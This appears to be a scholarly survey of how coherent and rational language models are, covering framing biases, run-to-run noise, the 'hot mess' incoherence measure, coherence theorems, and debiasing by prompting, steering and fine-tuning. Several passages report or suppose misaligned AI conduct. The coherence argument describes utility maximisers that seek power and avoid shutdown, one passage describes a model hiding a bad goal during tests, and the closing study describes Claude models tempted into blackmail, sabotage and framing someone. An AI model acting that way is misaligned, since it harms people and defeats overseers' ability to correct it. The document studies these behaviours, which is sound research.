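The results so far concern how well a model's choices fit together. Bini and colleagues instead compared models' answers with both the rational answer and the usual human one. They took 16 questions from the psychology literature. Ten were about beliefs, where Bayes' rule or another statistical principle gives the right answer, and six were about preferences, where expected utility theory sets the standard. They put each question to 12 models 100 times.

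One preference question consists of two problems that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979:

- You have been given $1,000. Choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500.

In both problems, the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000, and the sure option leaves you with $1,500. Most people take the sure gain in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count taking the sure option both times as rational. They class gambling both times as neither rational nor human-like. This is a little harsh, because someone who enjoys risk can gamble both times without being inconsistent.

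The table gives the number of questions on which most of a model's answers were of the stated kind, for the four large models that served as benchmarks:

| Model | Human-like, of 6 preference questions | Rational, of 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models were less rational than these on questions about beliefs, but less human-like on questions about preferences. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, answered five questions correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On preferences, Claude 3 Haiku, also a smaller model, gave human-like answers to three questions, and the older Claude 2 to only one. Size alone had a modest effect on preferences in this example, since Opus and Haiku differed by a single question.

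Two tasks closer to real finance showed the same split. In one, models saw past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. Like people, the smaller models overestimated how much each value influenced later ones, while the larger models judged this about right. In the other, models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The visually striking parts of a chart affected the larger models' decisions in a more human-like way.

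Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later. As models became more capable, their choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better, as people's do. On such a curve, a payment in n months is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value. If k is 0.1, $1,200 in three months is worth $923 today, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are moved a year further away, the $1,200 is worth $480 and the $1,000 is worth $455, so the model chooses the $1,200. A year later, it would switch to the $1,000, although nothing but the date had changed. The researchers did not observe such a reversal, because one option was always immediate, but it follows from the curve. An exponential curve, which takes off the same percentage every month, never produces a reversal, and it fitted the more capable models' choices less well.

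Bini and colleagues conjecture that human ratings explain the results on preferences. Developers train advanced models more heavily on what raters like, and raters may like the choices they would make themselves. For the results on beliefs, Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power help large models find the statistical truth. They tested neither idea. Itzhak and colleagues found evidence that slightly weakens the first, since their models developed human-like biases after training on example answers without ratings.

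Memory could also explain this pattern. Bini and colleagues used the psychologists' own questions, which many textbooks discuss. Textbooks give the correct answers to probability puzzles and report what most people choose when offered gambles. A larger model that remembered more of this material could become more rational on the puzzles and more human-like on the gambles, without any influence from raters. Testing models on unpublished questions would help separate the two explanations.

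All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model, so these counts are weak evidence about current systems. Knipper and colleagues' later survey found framing effects far less often in strong models than in weak ones. This need not contradict Bini and colleagues, because the survey's framing example, the choice between two surgeons, is a question of fact. It resembles the belief questions, on which larger models improved in both studies.

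### Consistent rankings of inconsistent descriptions

A model can pass every test for cycles and still treat the same money differently when it is called a loss. Suppose an agent ignores what it has already been given and values a gain of x dollars at √x and a loss of x dollars at −√x. It values the four options in the problems above as follows:

| Option | Value to the agent | Final amount |
|---|---|---|
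| Sure gain of $500 | 22.4 | $1,500 |
| Even chance of gaining $1,000 | 15.8 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Even chance of losing $1,000 | −15.8 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Sure loss of $500 | −22.4 | $1,500 |

This agent's choices are transitive, because it gives every description a number and always picks the higher one. A utility function would predict them without error. But whether it gambles depends on the wording, since the first and last rows leave it with the same money as each other, as do the two middle rows. A trader who controlled the wording could charge it for swapping the sure amount for the gamble, and charge it again for swapping back.

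Tests for cycles cannot detect this, because they describe each outcome in only one way. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording of their questions, and GPT-4o's rankings barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?" But they never described the same outcome once as a gain and once as a loss, so their results and those of Bini and colleagues could both be true of a single model.

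For Kahneman and Tversky, an agent that passes the first test but fails the second is irrational in one respect. They treat invariance to wording as a separate norm, so ranking descriptions consistently does not excuse violating it. In prospect theory, their account of how people choose, people likewise value gains and losses instead of final wealth.

Gigerenzer usually defends framing effects by arguing that a speaker's choice of words carries information. That defence hardly applies to these two problems, because they state every amount and probability. A defender could instead say that people rarely add up their total wealth before a small decision, and that thinking in gains and losses saves effort. But a language model would save only one addition and one subtraction, and Bini and colleagues put both problems in the same prompt.

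Ecological rationality also requires a measure of success, and the right measure depends on what the model is for. Some economists use language models in place of human participants in experiments, so for them an accurate answer is one a person would give. But a client who asks the same model whether to sell a falling share wants advice that doesn't change when the broker describes the position as a smaller gain rather than a loss.

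## Random inconsistency and systematic error

Kahneman and Tversky's account and Gigerenzer's both concern systematic departures from rational choice, which recur each time the same question comes up. A person with a fixed bias gives the same answer every time, and so does a person who relies on the take-the-best heuristic, except when guessing. Neither account explains why a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

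### Noise in human judgment

Late in his career, Kahneman studied this kind of inconsistency with Sibony and Sunstein. Their book *Noise* (2021) describes doctors who give different diagnoses to identical patients, and a single doctor who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. They call this unwanted variation noise. At one insurance company, they found that the premiums underwriters set for the same fictitious customers typically differed by 55%.

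*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives their equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

This is the earlier formula for prediction error, except that "noise" now means variation in the judgments themselves. Some noise comes from stable differences between judges, such as an oncologist who always marks a larger area for radiation than a colleague. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as tiredness. It is the closest human counterpart to a model's variation between runs, although the model varies because its software picks tokens at random.

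Noise reveals error even when nobody knows the right answer. If a judge would pass two different sentences for the same crime, at least one is wrong. But *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes a warning from Kahneman and his co-authors that a lack of noise does not imply a lack of error.

According to *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, inconsistency typically limits the quality of human judgment more than cognitive bias does. Careful thought can change the balance between the two. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports that, on base-rate problems, more reflective people made smaller errors but consistently gave base rates slightly too little weight. Less reflective people made larger errors that partly cancelled out, so their average answer was closer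 to the correct one.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Many worries about advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently, and would be dangerous if the goal were wrong. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it by surveying scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and a different six ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

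The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions defined it in several ways. One definition was how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, and another was whether the entity undermines itself. A thermostat meets the first definition well because its behaviour is so limited. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged that sensible actions may look incoherent to people who do not understand them.

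Less coherence would not make an intelligent agent harmless. Critics pointed out that people kill amoebas whenever they clean a kitchen, no matter how single-minded the amoebas are. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has 30.

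### Measuring the random share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the rankings with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They divided a model's error into squared bias and variance, where variance means scatter across repeated runs of one trained model, and defined

error-incoherence = variance / error.

"The Hot Mess of AI" measures a model's incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from random variation rather than consistent bias. A value of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means its failures are entirely random. The paper reports tests on three commercial reasoning models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini), the open Qwen3 family, and small networks trained for the study.

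| Task | What the model does | What varied between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 10 sets of worked examples, 3 runs each |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 10 sets of worked examples, 3 runs each |
| SWE-bench | Fixes 500 real software problems | 30 runs |
| Safety questions | States, for example, whether it minds being disconnected | 30 runs |
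| Synthetic optimiser | Steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

Only the software and safety tasks measure the variance from repeating the same input alone. On GPQA and MMLU, the variance also includes the model's sensitivity to which examples came before the question. In the synthetic task, the networks always output their most probable token, so the variance came entirely from the different starting points.

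Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when random error falls. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 25%. A better model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%. The share is higher because systematic error fell from 0.30 to 0.04, a much larger drop than the one in random error.

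This can happen with a single software test. If a model's code passes the test in a fraction p of runs, then

- error = 1 − p
- squared bias = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

and dividing the variance by the error leaves p. The error-incoherence is just the pass rate, so a model that goes from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time goes from 50% to 90% incoherent. Over many tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are spread. A model that passes each of ten tests 90% of the time scores 90%, while one that always passes nine and always fails the tenth scores 0, although both pass 90% of tests overall.

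*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. When a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the calculation treats close to 100% of its error on that question as variance, even if the model is right in 29 of 30 runs. The effect on the overall results is smaller, because Hägele and colleagues added up variance and error over all questions before dividing one by the other, and a question with few errors adds little to either sum. For their main results on the commercial models, they also asked for a probability for every option instead of a single letter, and they report the same pattern with both formats.

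### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding was that longer reasoning, or a longer series of actions, went with a larger random share of error for every model and task. This is not trivial, though one reader objected that models simply make more mistakes on harder tasks. A model could make those extra mistakes in the same way every time, and on a task with a single test, a lower pass rate would reduce the random share. Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question and found that those with more reasoning than the median were almost as accurate as those with less, but a much larger share of their error was random. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation. Length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, if a model writes more once its reasoning has gone wrong.

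The effect of size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easier groups, the random share of error was smaller in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest group, the share rose somewhat with size because systematic error fell faster than random error, but the trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the Qwen3 increases as noise. It adds that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the random share fell with size on four of the five groups and rose only slightly on the hardest. In the Llama 3 family, the random share did not rise even on the hardest MMLU questions.

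The objection in the critique is that the paper's abstract nevertheless emphasised the settings where larger models were more incoherent. This is fair, and the researchers call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" in their revised blog post.

In the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. According to the critique, the small networks' bias came from inability. Many stalled before reaching the lowest point, which is a consistent failure but hardly the pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems right, and it limits what we can learn about the goals of advanced AI from these networks, the largest of which had 5 million parameters.

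With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E, as statistics predicts, and left the bias unchanged. For the better model in the illustration, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.015 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.055, so the random share would fall from 60% to 27%. An agent often can't use this method, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

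Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer on every question, also reduced the share slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A budget applies to all runs, whereas the finding about length concerns the runs in which the model happened to write more, so the two results need not conflict. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help by giving the model more chances to go back and correct itself.

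### Consistent mistakes

Error-incoherence does not test whether a model's preferences or beliefs are consistent with one another. A model that shows the same preference cycle every time violates transitivity, but its answers have no variance. The measure also requires a correct answer, which questions of taste don't have. On factual questions, a model that always endorses the user's false belief scores as perfectly coherent.

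*Latent Coherence* (2026) separates instability from incoherence in models' probability judgments. It uses the law of total probability, under which

P(rain) = P(rain | wind) × P(wind) + P(rain | no wind) × P(no wind).

A model's answers for all of these probabilities may leave a gap between the two sides. The researchers worded some of the questions in three ways. If the gaps are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, they average to zero, and the model is unstable but shows no lasting incoherence. If the gap is 0.1 every time, the model's beliefs contradict one another regardless of the wording. Measured by error-incoherence, this second model would be the coherent one.

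The measure also cannot show whether a model has a goal. In an example from the LessWrong critique, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but the error is so small that the model could pursue almost any goal effectively. A model that hid a bad goal would also behave well during tests, so the data would contain only its ordinary mistakes. One commenter defended the paper, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, so mostly random failures are some evidence against such a goal. The argument is reasonable for tests in which a hidden goal would affect the answers, but science questions and software tests are rarely of that kind.

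Replying to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The researchers later changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". They also note that they could only use tasks with a definite right answer, and that they do not think training rewarded the wrong thing on those tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that systematic error would dominate as models improve. This limit is important because raters who reward agreement and tests that reward guessing both reward the wrong thing.

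Hägele and colleagues also assumed that every answer key was correct. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found a non-trivial amount of noise in the labels of two other tests. If a label is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer looks consistently biased, so mistakes in the answer key could make the random share of error look too small. The models date from summer 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

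### When randomness helps

Some scatter is useful. In a penalty shoot-out, a player who always shoots left is easy to stop, so a good player varies the direction unpredictably, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. *The Power of Noise* includes games and randomised controlled trials among its examples of useful randomness. A commenter on the LessWrong critique objected that error-incoherence would class a perfect player of such a game as highly incoherent. The objection does not affect the results on science questions, which have one right answer, but it is a good reason not to apply the measure to individual moves in a game.

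Randomness can also help an agent learn. Suppose one slot machine pays out 70% of the time and another 30%. People tend to choose such options roughly in proportion to how often they pay, which would win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always choosing the better machine would win 70%. But if the odds can change, someone who never tries the second machine will not notice when it becomes the better one. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which random variation in how people updated their estimates helped them when rewards were volatile.

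Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain reasons by sampling, using randomness to explore different hypotheses. People reverse about 25% of their choices between gambles of similar value when they face them again. When one gamble was plainly better, they contradicted themselves on only about 2% of occasions in one study and 5% in another. Slips of the finger would affect both kinds of choice about equally, so most of the noise must arise while people weigh the options. This fits the sampling proposal but does not show that the final choice should be random, because a reasoner can explore several hypotheses and then report the one with the most support.

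Variation in a language model's final answer is error when the question has one right answer, no opponent is trying to predict the model, and nobody learns anything from the variation. A nurse who asks for the correct dose of a drug gains nothing if the answer changes between runs, whereas a novelist who asks for ten opening lines wants variety. Setting the software to always pick the most probable token would make the nurse's answer repeatable, but if that answer is wrong, the random error becomes a systematic one.

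The harm from inconsistency is easy to see in agents that carry out long tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries again. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of an agent's results separately, and also checks whether it takes similar steps each time. Some of the variation comes from vague requests, which an agent can interpret in different ways. It could often avoid that failure by asking what the user meant.

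*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared agents' steps with those that successful runs usually shared. How closely an agent followed those steps varied most between runs on tasks where it sometimes succeeded. On tasks where it always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path. Bringing an agent back to the usual steps could therefore help on tasks it sometimes completes, but not on tasks it lacks the ability to do.

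## Whether further training would remove the departures

If language models depart from rational choice by mistake, they should do so less often as they learn more and think for longer, and a model that improves on one question should also improve on others that call for the same norm. If the departures are adaptations, more training will remove them only where it penalises them, and they should change when developers start rewarding something else.

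The earlier formula for training on human ratings, in which β measures how hard the training pushes, makes the second prediction exact. A model that starts by giving an incoherent answer 30% of the time ends up as follows:

| β × extra reward for the incoherent answer | Rate after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76% |
| 0 | 30% |
| −2 | 5% |

The fact that a departure persists through training can't show that it is useful, because mistakes that raters never notice also persist. It would be better evidence if two developers trained similar models and the same departure grew in one and shrank in the other, since a shared lack of ability cannot explain both results. The human evidence fits either account, because preference reversals that vanish once a trader exploits them could be mistakes that people corrected or habits that stopped being useful.

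### Why capable AI might become coherent

Some writers on AI safety expect incoherence to bring its own penalty. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, and then criticise it. The argument begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility when its preferences satisfy transitivity and three other axioms:

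- Completeness: it can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Continuity: its preferences change smoothly as probabilities change.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

The next premise is that an agent with incoherent preferences wastes things it values. In the money pump, a trader exploits the agent, but the agent can also waste things without a trader. Suppose an AI system runs a delivery company. It pays $30 to save an hour of driving in one city and turns down offers to save an hour for $10 in another. Moving $30 from the first city to the second would lose one hour of savings and gain three, so the company could save two more hours for the same money.

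A capable system, or whoever trains it, will presumably notice such waste and remove it. The conclusion is that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. This worries people because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, researchers have shown that maximisers with a wide range of utility functions seek power and avoid shutdown.

The argument is about adaptation, since it predicts coherence where incoherence leads to worse results. It gives good reason to expect a system trained to run a company to spend consistently, but much less reason to expect the same system to judge two moral dilemmas the same way regardless of which comes first, if nobody scores it on that.

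### Many ways to become coherent

Even an agent that wants to become coherent has to choose how. The laptop shopper prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences, and each repair leaves her with a different favourite:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

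Losing money isn't by itself a reason for her to prefer one of these repairs over another. Each trade looked like an improvement when she made it, so one can ask why she should trust her dislike of the total loss over her preference for each trade. People usually do trust their dislike of the total loss, and they seem to become more coherent with time, but that is a fact about people that the theorem doesn't explain. Pressure towards coherence therefore gives us little basis for predicting what an advanced system would end up wanting.

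Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires completeness. Suppose someone can't compare a teaching job with a medical one, and adding $100 to the teaching job doesn't change that. She might swap teaching plus $100 for medicine, then medicine for teaching without the $100, and end up $100 poorer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then keep the medical job, because teaching without the $100 is worse than the teaching offer she gave up.

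Gustafsson would reply that only the options still open should guide a choice. But Thornley's rule is easy to follow and stops the loss, which is what matters for predicting how an AI system will behave. The rule is a defence only of missing preferences, though, and most of the departures researchers have measured in language models are contradictory answers.

### How much coherence is possible

Full coherence may also be too hard to compute. A fund that chooses which of 60 projects to support has 2⁶⁰ possible portfolios, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. If the value of each project can depend in any way on the others, the fund may have to check every portfolio, which would take about 37 years at a billion a second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent with a practical amount of time can get close to the best choice only by breaking the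 axioms.

This resembles Thorstad's trade-off between accuracy and coherence, and it is a strong objection to the claim that any system will be perfectly coherent. It is a weaker objection to the worry about advanced AI, because a system could fall well short of perfect coherence and still be too coherent for any human to exploit.

Little also follows from the conclusion on its own, since even an agent that does nothing maximises a utility function that ranks doing nothing highest. To predict dangerous behaviour, one has to add that the agent's goals concern the future state of the world and not just its own immediate actions. Defenders of the argument accept this, and point out that people want capable agents precisely to reach outcomes when they can't specify the steps. That is plausible, but a person can pursue a fortune for decades while refusing to murder anyone for it, without ever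 working out what a murder would be worth.

People also pose a problem for the argument more generally. They are highly capable, yet they do not seem to maximise one fixed function. What they care about depends on whether they are at work, at home or in danger, and many would refuse a pill that replaced these values with a single goal. Such minds were evidently good enough to survive natural selection. The usual reply is that an AI system, unlike a human, might be able to edit its own mind, and that an agent content with its mixed values could still build a maximiser. Both points are fair. The human example shows that general ability doesn't require global coherence, but it is weak evidence about systems far more able than people.

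Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have developers build systems that are coherent only within a task, as a good tool is. Giving the system a separate goal for each task is not enough. An assistant that earns 10 points for finishing an easy request and 2 for a hard one, and tries to maximise its total, has a reason to talk its user into making easy requests. They propose that the assistant have no preference between different sequences of tasks, while still ranking the outcomes within each sequence. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale.

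Defenders can also reply that the argument is about agents that can pursue goals in the world at least as well as people, and that present models are not such agents. On this view, an inconsistent chatbot only shows that developers haven't built one yet. The reply is logically sound, but it means that no evidence we could collect now would count against the argument. A more useful version would predict that models become more coherent as they get closer to being such agents. So far, larger models have been more coherent than smaller ones on some norms but not on others.

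### Changing the prompt

Researchers have tried to reduce departures by changing what a model reads, its internal activity as it answers, or the weights it learned in training. Changing the prompt is the easiest. Bini and colleagues added one sentence to their 16 questions, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers, averaged over 12 models, rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs. A sentence asking the model to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points. These changes are small, given that on many of the preference questions more than half of a model's answers were human-like rather than rational.

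They then gave the models more help on three questions about gains, losses and probabilities. One prompt set out a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of final wealth, find the utility of each, weight it by its probability, and add up the results. Anyone who follows these steps will treat the two problems about $1,000 and $2,000 alike. With a square-root utility function and no other wealth, the sure option is worth √1,500, or 38.7, and the gamble is worth (√1,000 + √2,000)/2, or 38.2, in both versions. The procedure did not reduce the models' biases, so the models must have failed to follow it correctly. None of the 12 was a reasoning model, and a current one could probably do the arithmetic easily.

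Another prompt summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human biases and told the model to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like ones rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. It seems at least as likely that the model imitated the biases it read about, because Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading that people are.

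The effect of a debiasing instruction depends on the bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Debiasing instructions raised a score for independence from position by 40.5%. But on judgment problems such as anchoring, these instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4%, and they had almost no effect on whether a model's comparison of two items depended on their order.

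The large gain needs careful interpretation because the score is highest when a model picks the first option half the time, although chance is 37%. A model that chose at random would therefore score only 0.74 out of 1. The models' bias toward the first option clearly fell, but a model could get a perfect score and still pick that option more often than chance.

### Testing a guess

Prompts worked better when they told models what to do and the models had room to reason. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" and learn little. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would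 show that the guess is wrong. Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for the preference for tests that fit one's own guess.

Whether this habit is a fault depends on the environment, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987. Suppose the hidden rule is "increasing even numbers" and the guess is "increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3, which fits the guess, gets a "no" and refutes it. The habit works well when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess and badly when it is broader. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, so the habit worked badly in their games.

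They tested eight models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, on 80 games of up to 45 rounds. One extra instruction asked the model to take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Another asked it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The table gives the average share of games in which a model found the rule:

| Configurations | No extra instruction | Think of opposites | Look for two rules |
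|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The article reports an overall rise from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the results for configurations with reasoning. Without reasoning, the models did worse when they looked for two rules.

Reasoning by itself helped the Qwen3 models find more rules but made their testing more one-sided. With reasoning off, Qwen3 32B found 33% of the rules and made one test that contradicted its guess for every two that fitted it. With reasoning on, it found 41% but made only one contradicting test for every seven that fitted. The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same direction. This counts against the simple prediction that more thought shrinks every error.

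### Steering the model's internal activity

A second approach leaves both the prompt and the weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they encouraged or discouraged a heuristic. One of each pair might state that past examples are a reliable guide to the future, and the other that they are not. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction v, and then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered:

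new activations = old activations − α × v,

where α sets the strength.

At the best settings, Huang and colleagues' steering reduced biased answers by 26–32% in Llama and Qwen. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against judgment biases, 10.8 when steered against biases in processing information, and hardly any when steered against the other two families of bias.

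The controls cast doubt on whether steering removed a specific bias. Random directions also reduced biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of bias worked about as well on the others. Changing the activations in almost any direction may disrupt whatever the model was going to do, which would also explain Qwen's losses elsewhere. Steering might still be useful for studying biases, but these results give little reason to use it to remove them.

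### Changing the weights

Post-training changes the weights themselves, and its effect on coherence varies from one developer to another. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability that it would not happen. The two should add up to 100%. They compared 11 pretrained models with the chat versions that developers had made from them, using 60 scenarios. These are the average sums for the two families with several pairs:

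| Model | Sum before post-training | Sum after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 114.6 | 109.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 116.1 | 102.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 116.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3 | 107.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.6 | 118.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 101.9 | 121.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.9 | 112.2 |

Post-training lowered the sum in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Across all 11 pairs, which include one Gemma and one Mistral model, the sum moved closer to 100 in five cases and further away in six, so post-training does not reliably reduce incoherence. The opposite changes in Qwen and Llama would be expected if departures depend on what training rewards. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training favoured helpfulness and Qwen's favoured truthfulness, but they did not test this. Some of the figures from before post-training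 are also uncertain, because about 40% of the answers from the two pretrained Llama 3.1 models were unusable.

Cho and Koshiyama add a plan's probability of success to its probability of failure, and call a sum above 100% optimism and a sum below 100% pessimism. Their score is a good measure of incoherence, but it doesn't show whether a forecast is optimistic or pessimistic, because swapping the two probabilities leaves the sum unchanged. A model that gave every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would be very optimistic but score as neutral. In their opening example, a startup has a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which adds up to 85% and so counts as pessimistic.

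Recent models have the problem too. Among the 16 that Cho and Koshiyama tested most fully, the average sum of the two estimates ranged from 92.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. When the scenario stated the probability, every model reported it correctly and the incoherence disappeared. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that this removed about a third of the model's 10-point excess. But the excess is in the sum of two estimates, so if both fell by 3.6 points, the sum fell by 7.2 and the warning removed about 70% of the excess.

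Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on two other norms. The models broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases, but in 27–47% of cases they failed to keep raising or lowering a probability as the evidence grew stronger over four steps. A student who studies for longer, for example, should never seem less likely to pass. They think post-training corrects one-step rules more readily than rules that span several steps. That may be right, but they did not run these tests on the pretrained versions. The gap could also arise because a sequence of four estimates offers more chances for error than a single comparison, or because the conjunction rule is much better known.

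### Whether corrections carry over

A correction is more useful if it also works on problems outside the training data. Jhaveri and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on triples the models had proposed when instructed to think of opposites. The training data left out the instruction, so the models had to learn to do this without being told. After training, they found hidden rules without the instruction about as often as they previously had with it.

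The habit partly carried over to a game in which the player places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. The fine-tuned models did better there than the originals, but worse than the originals with an explicit instruction. The models also attempted competition mathematics problems, with up to five more tries after a wrong answer. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the problems from one contest, up from 33%, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were too small to distinguish from chance.

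This result is encouraging because a game about triples has little in common with a mathematics contest. But in mathematics, the fine-tuned models were compared only with the original ones. The smaller model had written over 50% more per turn when thinking of opposites, so fine-tuning may have taught it to reason for longer in general. Fine-tuning another copy on ordinary games of the same length would help show whether longer reasoning explains the result.

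The most detailed evidence on how corrections spread concerns a different kind of behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios that tempted Anthropic's Claude models into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
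|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, and it explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the advice looked least like the test. It also led to the best overall behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving behaviour on the held-out audits, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. The rate of misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of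 how it should behave.

What a model learned earlier also affects how a correction spreads. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. As in the shopper's problem, the same correction can lead to more than one consistent outcome.

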